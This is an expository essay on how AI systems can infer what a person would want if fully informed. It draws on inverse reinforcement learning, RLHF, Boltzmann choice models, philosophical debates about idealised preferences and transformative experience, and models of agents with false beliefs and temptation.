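# Learning What a Person Would Want if Fully Informed, from Demonstrations and Feedback

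## What does it mean to learn what a person would want if fully informed?

An AI system that works for someone has to find out what that person wants. Programmers can rarely write this down in advance, so systems often learn it from evidence, mainly demonstrations and feedback. A *demonstration* is a record of the person doing a task. *Feedback* is the person's judgement of behaviour shown to them, usually a rating or a choice between two options. Both depend on what the person knows and believes at the time. But the system should often aim for the person's *informed preference*, which is what they would want if they had all the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. The person who supplies the evidence is the *teacher*, and the AI that learns from it is the *system*.

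The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a small example of the gap in *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it; the man only thinks he has one. But if he does drink it, his desire and his belief explain the act in the ordinary way, and he is acting rationally relative to that false belief.

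A robot bartender watches a man reach for a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. When it asks which bottle he wants, he points to the same one. His action and his words agree, and a bartender that trusts them will serve him petrol. His informed preference is for gin, which is in another bottle or not in the house at all.

Williams described the man's desire in two ways. It can be seen as a desire to drink *what is in this bottle*, which he has only because of his false belief, or as a desire to drink *gin*, which he would still have if he knew the truth. On the second description, his only mistake is thinking that this bottle will satisfy the desire. A system that aims at the informed preference has to tell these desires apart without observing either directly. Williams also pointed out that someone may want a thing because he has never properly imagined what it would be like, and may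 stop wanting it once he does. That is why the definition requires good reasoning as well as facts.

### What an AI system might follow

People who write about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right aims) distinguish six things that a system could follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. These often coincide, but the example of the thirsty man helps show where they differ.

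Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. His instruction is his literal request, "pour me some of that", and a system that follows it would give him petrol. His intention is what he means by the request, so a system that follows intentions would look for the gin. But intentions can also rest on mistakes. If he started a new medicine this morning and doesn't know that it reacts badly with alcohol, he still intends to have a gin and tonic, but he would ask for just the tonic if he knew. His revealed preferences are whatever his behaviour indicates that he prefers, and picking up the bottle suggests that he prefers petrol.

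Interests and values also differ from the informed preference because more information may not bring what the man wants any closer to them. His interests are what is objectively good for him. If he knows exactly what drink is doing to his liver, has thought about it, and still wants the gin, then his informed preference is for gin even though it is not in his interest. Williams considered a person who needs medicine but has no wish to preserve his health. He concluded that if this indifference does not rest on a false belief and would survive reflection, the person has no reason, in his sense of the word, to take the medicine. He added that we are seldom in a position to know this. Values concern what the man morally ought to do, and he may still want the gin when he knows it belongs to his flatmate.

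An informed preference corrects a person's errors but otherwise leaves their ends alone. That makes it attractive for a system that serves one person, but the system may need further limits, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt themselves or somebody else. A machine can record instructions and behaviour, but not what someone would have wanted under conditions that never held. Somebody therefore has to decide what correction to apply, and philosophers dispute whether there is always a definite answer about what the person would want.

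### The learning problem

The problem has four parts: a reward function, a teacher, the evidence and the system. The *reward function*, which is hidden from the system, scores each situation or action by the teacher's preferences. The teacher also has beliefs about the situation and habits of choice, such as haste or a fondness for the familiar. Preferences, beliefs and habits together produce the evidence. The system has only this evidence and must infer the reward function from it.

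In the language of probability, the system considers many combinations of reward function, beliefs and habits, and scores each one by Bayes' rule:

P(combination | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | combination) × P(combination)

The first factor on the right is how likely that combination was to produce this evidence, and the second is how plausible the combination was beforehand. A man who reaches for the petrol might like gin and be wrong about what is in the bottle, or he might like petrol and know what he is getting. Both explanations fit the reach equally well, so the system can rule out a taste for petrol only through the second factor, which expresses what it already assumed about people.

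The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, introduces it with a thermostat that tries to keep a room at 70°F. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and a sensible one here is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. (In general a policy may assign probabilities to actions instead of fixing one.) Suppose the reward is 1 for every minute that the room is comfortable and 0 for every other minute. The *return* is the total reward over a whole course of events, so over a day it is the number of comfortable minutes. Many set-ups also discount later rewards, by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. If J(π) is the return to expect from policy π, and J* is the highest value that any policy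 can reach, then

regret(π) = J* − J(π)

The best policy yields 1,400 comfortable minutes and the actual one yields 1,250, so the regret is 150. Both numbers must come from the *true* reward function. A thermostat that has wrongly learned that the household likes 60°F can score perfectly on its learned reward function while everyone in the house is cold.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for a policy. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this definition to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's work of 2000. They also point out that a robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. Its fixed aim should be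 to do well by the person's reward function, and it should use what it learns to get better at that.

Classical IRL assumes that the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal, but even then many reward functions fit it. The extreme case is a reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) learns from people's judgements instead of their behaviour. It suits goals that people recognise more easily than they define. In Lambert's example, a reader can choose between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish even though no formula settles which is better. The classic method, from around the time of ChatGPT's release in 2022, had three steps. Developers first trained a language model on about 10,000 examples of instructions and good answers. Next they collected people's choices between pairs of answers, for about 100,000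 prompts, and used them to fit a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a score. Finally they trained the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The score covers a whole answer, so in this setting the reward and the return are the same number. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models go through many more rounds than this, and RLHF is one of several methods used, along with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

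IRL and RLHF developed as separate fields with different tools, but as Lambert notes, they share the underlying problem of finding a reward function that accounts for what people did or said.

### From choices to numbers

People do not choose the better option every time, so a system needs some assumption about how often they slip. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*: people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. For two options A and B with rewards R(A) and R(B),

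P(choose A) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))]

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, the probability that they pick the better option approaches 1.

Suppose someone choosing a film values a thriller at 2 and a comedy at 1. With β = 1, they pick the thriller with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73% of the time. With β = 3, they pick it about 95% of the time. Values of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference. The standard RLHF reward model uses the same equation with β = 1, where it is called the Bradley–Terry model.

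Using this model to infer rewards from choices has a limit. If the viewer picked the thriller 73 times out of 100, then β times the difference in reward is about 1. That could be a difference of 1 with β = 1, or a difference of 0.1 with β = 10, meaning a person ten times as reliable. The counts determine only the product. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in robotics, where each feature of a task gets its own β for how much attention the teacher paid to it. If a teacher's demonstrations vary a lot in how close the robot's arm passes to a laptop, the teacher may not mind about the laptop or may not have been thinking about it, and demonstrations alone cannot show which. The paper proposes that the robot prompt the teacher for more demonstrations aimed at the neglected feature.

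Slips can also help a system learn what a person wants. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a system that watches someone who is still learning what they like, such as a user of a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. A system can then do nearly as well as the person by predicting that their latest choice is the best one. But no algorithm can guarantee to recover the reward function itself, because in some cases its average error never shrinks, however long the record. If instead the person makes Boltzmann choices, and their estimates of their own rewards converge on the truth, then counting how often they choose each option is enough to recover the rewards, given β and a fixed total for the rewards. If a viewer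 always picked the thriller, the system could learn only that they like it most, but if they pick the comedy 27 times in 100, it can also work out how much more they like the thriller.

There are two standards for having "learned" a preference. If the options stay the same, the system only needs to know which one the person would think best. If it must weigh a small gain in one thing against a loss in another, it also needs to know how much each would matter to them.

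The formula has a more serious gap here. It accounts for random mistakes, which average out over many choices, but not for false beliefs, which can produce the same mistake each time. If the man were offered the same bottle on a hundred evenings, and somebody stopped him each time before the first sip without telling him why, he would reach for it nearly every time. A system that treats his choices as noisy evidence of how much he likes the bottle's actual contents would only become more confident that he likes petrol.

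### Why the preference is unknown

A system may lack information about what its teacher wants for three different reasons: the teacher knows but has not said, lacks facts, or has not formed a view.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person knows her reward function and the system does not, and that both receive the reward it assigns. In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the system watches, and the system can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips. Considering only the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A system that initially treats all values of θ as equally likely learns from this only that θ is above 0.5. It estimates θ at about 0.75 and makes 90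 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. Fifty of each would have been worth 50, so the regret is 3.2. If she had made one of each, giving up 0.04 in value, a system that expected her to be teaching it could have inferred that she likes them about equally. She could also have told it so directly, because in this example she already knows what she wants and only needs to communicate it.

Better communication doesn't help when the teacher lacks the relevant facts. The man with the petrol would answer any question about the bottle sincerely but wrongly. The missing fact can also be about the AI. People's judgements of an agent's behaviour depend on what they believe the agent can do, which is the subject of *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). Or the missing fact can be about the teacher. In the model that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, the viewer has a reward function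 from the start and discovers it by watching films.

The hardest case is the teacher who has not formed a view, since there may be nothing yet to discover. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He thought that people often form their preferences only when asked for them, like the baseball umpire in an old joke who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them".

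Slovic's main example is a pair of bets that he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average. When the gamblers chose between the bets, they picked each about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. They did not lack information, since they could see the odds and payoffs. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when naming a price and on the odds when choosing, so the two questions produce different rankings. Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect, and two teams eventually did, in markets with repetition,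 feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. It is not obvious whether those traders discovered what they had wanted all along or settled on something to avoid further penalties.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, extend this worry to the ratings used to train language models. They place answers on a scale from "non-attitudes", which people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion, through preferences people build on the spot, to genuine preferences. In their tests on two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They grant that many comparisons, where one answer is plainly better, are probably sound. To tell the cases apart, they propose checking whether people answer consistently, for example on another day or when the question is worded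 differently.

Checks of this kind can expose a teacher who has no settled view, but they don't help with one who is consistently mistaken. The man with the petrol would pass them all, because he would point to the same bottle if asked again tomorrow in different words.

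## Is there a definite answer to what a fully informed person would want?

The man with the petrol has one false belief, and one fact would correct it, so it is easy to say what he would want if he knew. Most questions about an informed preference are harder. Someone choosing a career, or deciding whether to have children, has many relevant facts to take in, including what each life would feel like to live.

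Philosophers have tried since the nineteenth century to specify what being fully informed would involve. Most of them wanted to explain what makes something good for a person, and they answered that it is good because the person would want it once fully informed. A system can use their procedures without accepting that answer, but only if the procedures give a result.

### Four definitions

John Stuart Mill compared options two at a time and asked what someone who knew both would choose. Sobel (2009) states the test in *Subjectivism and Idealization* as follows: x does more for a person's well-being than y if that person is fully acquainted with both and prefers x for its own sake, with moral considerations playing no part. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want to eat it, but they might love it if they tried it.

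The economist John Harsanyi replaced acquaintance with information and careful reasoning. He distinguished the preferences people show from their *true preferences*, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good frame of mind for choosing.

Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for bringing the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. Suppose a woman avoids her neighbour's spaniel because a dog bit her when she was four. If she dwells on the fact that the spaniel has never hurt anyone, and her fear fades and she no longer wants to avoid it, her wish was not rational in Brandt's sense. If she still wants to avoid the dog, her wish is rational, even if her neighbour finds it odd.

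Peter Railton changed the account so that the informed person considers the life of his actual, uninformed self. On Railton's version, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of errors in reasoning. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) calls this the advice model, in which the informed self advises the actual self.

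The change matters whenever becoming informed would also change a person's tastes. Suppose a system shops for a man who enjoys an £8 red wine. To be fully informed about wine, he would have to taste hundreds of bottles, which might train his palate so that he would gladly pay £80 for a Burgundy. If the system buys what the informed man would want for himself, the actual man pays an extra £72 for a difference he can hardly taste. Railton's advisor takes the actual man's palate into account and recommends the £8 bottle. In Shemmer's other example, a labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems, but that gives the actual labourer no reason to spend his evening proving one.

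Shemmer also found that the advice model has no rule for how the advisor should adjust his own desires to suit the actual man. "Leave out whatever he wouldn't enjoy" works for wine, but it relies on the notions of pleasure and well-being that the definition was supposed to explain. So does telling the advisor to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being. Without such a rule, an advisor who wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self would meet the definition. This circularity is less of a problem for someone designing an AI system, who isn't trying to define well-being and can stipulate goodwill. But the designer then has to decide what goodwill consists of, and different decisions will lead to different advice.

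### Can one mind take in all the relevant lives?

A person can compare wines in an afternoon by tasting them, but trying out different careers or marriages would take a lifetime for each one. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that this makes the full-information approach unworkable. Gwern's online essay *Against utilitarianism* presents Sobel's argument as a series of dilemmas.

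If the judge only reads reports of the possible lives, she misses whatever can be learned only by living them. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. A judge who remembers many of them can't experience the next as someone who has never kissed anybody would. She could instead forget each life before starting another, but then she reaches her verdicts at different times and in different states of mind, and they may conflict. If she thinks best of the monastery just after living there, and best of the navy just after serving in it, the two judgements have to be combined, and nobody has specified a method for doing so.

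Connie Rosati argued that the problem lies in the judge's personality. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts choosing a life with choosing ice cream. Someone can try liquorice and peach and remain the same person with the same tastes. But to appreciate fully either a life of sympathetic attention to others or a life of resolute obtuseness, a person must already be a certain sort of person. A judge who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she might have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

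Norlin replies that Rosati shows such a judge to be very hard to imagine, but not impossible. He adds that her argument works only against definitions that require a person to know *everything* about her options, and not against those that require her to know only as much as she can. Some well-known definitions require less than full information. Sobel points out that Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine the options accurately.

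*Against utilitarianism* attacks a different premise, that the judge must never make a mistake. A judge who may err can work from partial information and sometimes contradict herself, as people do when they choose a flat. This seems right, but it leaves open what to conclude when two equally good judges disagree. A commenter on the essay, torekp, suggested that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend life A and others recommend life B, neither life may be better for that person. A definition of well-being may not have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head.

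In the comments on the essay, readers also debated how much the objection proves. One said he could easily judge a day spent with a good book to be better than a day of being beaten up by baboons. A second replied with a parody based on Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether every computer program will eventually stop. A program whose only instruction is "halt" does not refute that proof. A third reader made what seems the most useful point, that someone who can't judge every conceivable pair of lives may still be able to judge all the pairs that actually come up.

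Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible available, though he thought the serious criticisms of them had not been answered.

### Does the informed self speak for the actual one?

Even if an ideal advisor is possible, the person she advises may not care what she thinks. In another of Rosati's examples, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must be able to empathise with the friends to know how this feels to them, and may then want her to stop. If the woman herself has no empathy, the advice may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that a chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the pie. Rosati thought the woman could fairly object that the informed person isn't really her, and also worried that so much new experience might give the advisor character traits the woman would find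 repugnant.

Rosati partly answered this herself. People look for a better-informed view because they have concerns that their present view doesn't settle, and she allowed that an advisor who addresses those concerns can have authority even if the advisor is in many ways a different person. Beaulieu (1997) adds that a person's motivations include her ideals about what sort of person to be, so an advisor can draw on those as well as on her current wants. Sobel thinks that people worry too much about informed desires being alien to them. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be odd for a visitor to refuse because the desires he formed on hearing the answer would be alien to him.

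A restaurant tip only helps the visitor get something he already wanted. Shemmer considers a harder case, in which a person's informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts allow but don't require, and then wants his actual self to convert too. Shemmer limits the informed self's advice to what could, at least in principle, be justified to the actual person, or to somebody that person has good reason to trust. "That bottle holds petrol" easily meets this condition, but "you would agree with me if you had converted" does not. An AI system could similarly act on a predicted change of mind only when it can give reasons that start from something the teacher already cares about.

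### Experiences that change what a person values

L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* describes two ways an experience can transform someone (her definitions are quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without that kind of experience, and personally transformative if it changes her point of view enough to revise her core preferences. Having a child, Paul's main example, is both, while a first taste of Vegemite is probably only epistemically transformative.

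One of Paul's examples is a chance to become a vampire. In an extract published by Oxford University Press, the vampires all love their new lives and would never go back, but they can't explain why to a human. She concludes that a human cannot make an informed choice about joining them.

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about a transformative experience before they have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry, Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind argues that someone with a good imagination can use the experience of babysitting to imagine it. Paul answers Harman that someone with so much relevant experience may already have gone through the transformation. This reply is consistent, but it weakens Paul's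 claim, because whether parenthood is transformative then depends on each person's history.

Statistics about other people are of limited help. Sarah Moss imagines that half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural can't take 50% as her own chance of describing it that way. A system with records of a million births could find many more such groups than she could, but it couldn't be sure it had found the one that matters for her.

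The change in preferences is a separate difficulty, and no amount of information removes it. Write U_h(x) for how good option x is by a human's preferences, and U_v(x) for how good it is by a vampire's. Suppose that each prefers their own life:

U_h(human) > U_h(vampire) and U_v(vampire) > U_v(human)

Both options then satisfy the rule "choose what you will be glad you chose." Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses a case in which neither option does. Someone knows that she will prefer being single if she marries, and prefer being married if she stays single. Knowing this in advance doesn't give her a stable preference to go by.

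Adding the two sets of preferences together would need a common scale, which we can't infer from choices because a vampire who valued everything at 100 points more would make the same choices. Appealing to Railton's advisor doesn't settle the matter either, because an advisor who knows vampire life vividly enough may have acquired a vampire's tastes.

Paul's solution, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* describes it, is for a person to ask whether she values finding out what it is like to be a vampire, regardless of whether she would enjoy it, instead of asking how good being one would be. She can answer that with the preferences she has now. A system could ask a teacher the same thing about emigrating or having a child, and it might get a settled answer even where "which life would you prefer?" has none.

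### Why correct people's desires at all?

David Enoch asked in 2005 what justifies correcting a person's desires to what they would be if the person were fully informed. People who want to know the time have a reason to keep their watches working, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter, since whatever the watch showed would be right. Enoch thought that philosophers who say desires make things good are in this second position. Better information can make desires more accurate only if desires track what is good rather than make it so.

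One argument for correcting desires is that without correction nobody could ever be wrong. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, argues this about moral attitudes. If disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for me, reflection would be pointless, because I would already be as discerning as anyone could be. Enoch would grant that corrected desires give more believable results, but he objected that getting the results one hoped for is not by itself a reason to correct them.

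Sobel replies with a reason that doesn't depend on the results. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for the thing the person imagines rather than for the option itself. Correct information makes it a desire for the option as it is. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers clean the person's palate between flavours and make sure that no toothpaste lingers. The facts they have to get right are about what each flavour is like to eat, so they can run the test without knowing which flavour will win.

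I find this convincing as far as it concerns errors about the option.

 It says less about which experiences a person needs, or in what order.

Some cases don't require working out what a person would want if fully informed. Sobel notes that information about the petrol only tells the man how to get what he already wants. Donald Hubin builds a theory on cases of this kind, in which a person's actual basic desires are kept and only their beliefs about how to satisfy them are corrected. Enoch objects that Hubin must still explain why basic desires count and others do not. The distinction is still useful for a system, because correcting a teacher's mistakes about means doesn't change their ends, and the answer is often definite. The objections from Sobel, Rosati and Paul apply mainly when new information would change the ends.

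### Informed preferences as a target for AI

In 2020, Iason Gabriel compared informed preferences with instructions, interests and other possible targets for AI. He had doubts about informed preferences because observation alone can't show how to correct a person's actual preferences, and because well-informed people can still want to do harm. Some philosophers would rule out harmful aims by defining rationality to include better ends, but they disagree about which ends those are.

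Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, reply that Gabriel is "too quick to dismiss" this target. They sketch an account of idealised observers and propose an empirical method for approximating their preferences. If the method works, it largely addresses the worry about evidence. Whether harmful preferences remain a worry depends on what the idealisation includes. Adding impartiality or concern for others would rule out many of them, but the result would then be partly a moral standard, not just what the person would want.

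*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a list of preferences doesn't settle what counts as "full information" or which conditions distort a choice. Designers have to decide both using judgements from outside the list.

The best-known proposal of this kind in AI is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put forward in 2004. He meant it for humanity as a whole, but the part about individuals can be used separately. The system works out what the teacher would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wish they were. In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so the system gives him box B. Considering who the teacher wishes they were goes beyond Harsanyi's requirements of facts and careful reasoning, because it lets a smoker's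 wish not to crave cigarettes count against the craving. Yudkowsky expected that some extrapolations would contradict themselves, vary unpredictably or end up too far from the present person to explain to them, and he wanted the system to give these less weight. *Against utilitarianism* notes that the proposal closely resembles Brandt's theory, and this resemblance suggests that Sobel's objections apply to it too.

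### Preferences that people build as they choose

All these definitions assume that a person already has desires before learning the facts. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people instead construct their preferences from their reasons and values. Slovic's gamblers, who ranked two bets differently when choosing between them and when pricing them, are one sign of this. A woman with a job offer in a distant city and an ailing father at home, for example, may have no existing ranking of her options. She has reasons on both sides, and part of deciding is working out how much each should count.

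Her preferences may also be *incomplete*, meaning that neither option is better for her and they aren't equally good. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. If the two were equally good, another £1,000 a year would make her prefer the job. If she is still just as torn, they weren't equally good.

Constructed preferences can still be predictable if what they are built from is stable. Edelman and colleagues argue that a system should represent the reasons behind a choice, because a ranking alone leaves them out. A person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from other people. A system that represented the cause could better predict what the person would choose if the pressure stopped. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical.

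*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and argues that asking people for their preferences helps to form them. The evidence it reviews includes a well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. This complicates any definition that relies on full information, because the same facts can be presented in different ways. Harsanyi's requirement of careful reasoning helps, since a careful person would notice that 90% survival and 10% mortality are equivalent, but it helps less in deciding how long that person should think about the 10% who die.

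A system may still have something to learn. Kanwal and Tran also report that making a choice changes people's later preferences mostly when the original ones were weak or uncertain, and that broad values such as security and benevolence are fairly persistent. So a definite answer is more likely for some questions than for others, but the questions without one may include some of the biggest decisions in a person's life.

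### What a learning system needs

A reward function ranks every pair of outcomes or makes them exactly equal. If informed preferences are incomplete, no such function can represent them correctly. But a system may not need a full ranking. It could consider several reasonable ways of informing the teacher, let R_i be the reward function that results from the i-th way, and count A as better than B only if

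R_i(A) > R_i(B) for every i

Suppose one way of informing the thirsty man is to tell him what is in the bottle, a second is to add his latest blood test, and a third is to add an afternoon on a liver ward. He might still want a gin and tonic after either of the first two, but only the tonic after the third. In all three cases, petrol would be his last choice. The system then has a definite answer to the urgent question, which is whether he would want the petrol, but not to whether he would want the gin.

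Unanimity is a strict standard, and one eccentric procedure could block every answer. It is tempting to ask only for a majority, but majorities can go round in circles. Suppose three ways of informing someone produce these rankings of places to live:

| Way of informing | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | City | Coast | Village |
| B | Coast | Village | City |
| C | Village | City | Coast |

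Two of the three favour the city over the coast, two favour the coast over the village, and two favour the village over the city. A system that followed the majority could keep moving the teacher from one place to the next indefinitely. A single ranking can support at most k − 1 of the k steps in a circle of k options, so a system can rule out circles by requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the rankings to agree on each step. This threshold rises with the number of options, from more than two-thirds for three options to more than 90% for ten.

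The designer must still decide which ways of informing someone are reasonable. Hypnosis is not, and neither is presenting a set of true facts chosen to sell a product. But excluding bad procedures is easier than identifying the single correct one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also list ways to represent the answers that remain, such as giving each option a range of values instead of one number. If the job is worth between 4 and 7 and staying at home between 5 and 6, the ranges overlap and the system does not rank either option above the other.

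A standard reward model can't distinguish this situation from a real tie, because it gives the two options nearly equal scores in both cases. The small-improvement test can separate them. Suppose the woman would take the job with the extra £1,000 over the same job without it 95% of the time. With β = 1, that is a difference in reward of about 3. If the original job and staying at home were truly tied, the formula predicts that she would also choose the improved job over staying at home 95% of the time. If she still chooses it only about half the time, a model that assigns one number to each option is the wrong model of what she wants, and collecting more of her choices will not fix it.

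## What can demonstrations show when the person acts on false beliefs?

Even when a teacher has a definite informed preference, a demonstration shows it only in combination with what they believed at the time. Suppose someone walks the long way across town, stops at a noodle shop that has closed for the day, and goes on to eat somewhere else. A system that assumes people know all the relevant facts can't explain this route well, and might attribute it to chance or to an enjoyment of walking. A system that allows for ignorance can consider that the person wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

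To infer a teacher's preferences from demonstrations that may rest on false beliefs, a learning system needs a *belief model*, which describes what the teacher believes given what they have seen. It also needs some account of the *planner*, the process that turns a person's preferences into behaviour, including any biases.

### A person who can be ignorant and tempted

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer preferences, beliefs and biases together. They describe a person by the reward that each outcome gives them, the probability they assign to each way the world might be, how steeply they discount the future, and how noisy their choices are. The person then picks action a with probability

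P(a) ∝ exp(β × EU(a))

This is the Boltzmann rule again, except that EU(a) is the expected total reward from a *according to the person's own beliefs*. A reward that arrives after d steps counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, so a larger k means more impatience.

This kind of discounting makes people change their minds as time passes. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today instead. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they prefer the $110 (110/32 is more than 100/31). But on day 30, they want the $100. The γ^t discounting standard in reinforcement learning never produces this reversal.

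Evans and colleagues put their simulated people on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Suppose a donut gives her 10 points at once and takes away 8 one step later, while the vegetarian meal gives 5 points at once and 5 more a step later. In total, the meal is worth 10 and the donut only 2. When she is four steps from the donut shop and six from the cafe, with k = 1, the donut is worth 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.7 to her and the meal 5/7 + 5/8 = 1.3, so she heads for the cafe. At the donut shop's door, the donut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth 2.9, so she goes in.

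When Alice planned her route, she wrongly assumed that she would weigh things at the door the same way she did at the start. Evans and colleagues call this being *naive*. Beth has the same tastes but is *sophisticated*, meaning she correctly predicts her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

The system sees only the routes. It applies Bayes' rule to whole descriptions of a person, giving each part a uniform prior within fixed limits and trying every combination on a grid of values. The two main explanations for Alice's route are that her choices are very noisy, or that she is naive and prefers the cafe to donuts, but not by enough to resist the donuts at the door.

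### A detour with several explanations

Beth's longer route passes the noodle shop. If the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it, her walk has another explanation: she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. Her tastes and her beliefs now depend on each other. With made-up numbers, suppose that a person takes the long route 90% of the time if they like noodles best and think the shop is open, and 10% of the time otherwise. If all four combinations of taste and belief were equally likely beforehand, then after seeing the detour their probabilities are:

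| | Thinks the noodle shop is open | Knows it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Likes noodles best | 75% | 8% |
| Likes something else best | 8% | 8% |

The system now assigns an 83% probability to her liking noodles best. That probability rises to 90% if the system learns that she thought the shop was open, and falls back to 50% if it learns that she knew the shop was closed, because the detour is then no evidence about noodles. Evans and colleagues' model shows the same pattern. A system that assumes full knowledge in effect deletes the middle column, which contains the most likely explanation.

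Beth's next outing could help distinguish between the remaining explanations. She has now seen the closed shutters, and the model updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, as it does the system's. If she takes the long way again the next evening, she is more likely to be avoiding donuts. This inference requires information about what she has seen, which is easy to get on a grid with a few shops and much harder to get in a town.

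In another test, the person eats at the donut shop on two of three trips and takes the long detour to the vegetarian cafe on the other. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05) that they prefer the cafe, even though they went to the donut shop more often, because someone who simply liked donuts best would have no reason to go so far to avoid them. A model without temptation infers that they prefer donuts and treats the detour as noise. The probability of 0.59 is not far above even, but it rises when the prior gives less weight to people who act very noisily.

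The model treats undiscounted reward as the person's real preference and discounting as a bias. The routes don't require this; it is a decision about what reasoning well involves. Someone who thinks a donut now really is worth an hour's regret would decide differently.

### Do people read the routes the same way?

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements. In their first experiment, 120 people each saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They had already seen the character go efficiently to the cafe on two outings, and they knew that the character had accurate information. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. They gave lower ratings to wanting variety and liking long walks.

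That design left little room for false beliefs. The second experiment dropped the earlier outings and the assurance that the character was well informed, and asked people to explain the route in their own words. There were 31 answers about Alice and 40 about Beth. People mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly and agreed with people on the three most likely for each route. It rated temptation less likely because temptation explains the route only if the rewards fall in a narrow range, where donuts are good enough to tempt the character but not good enough to be the character's first choice.

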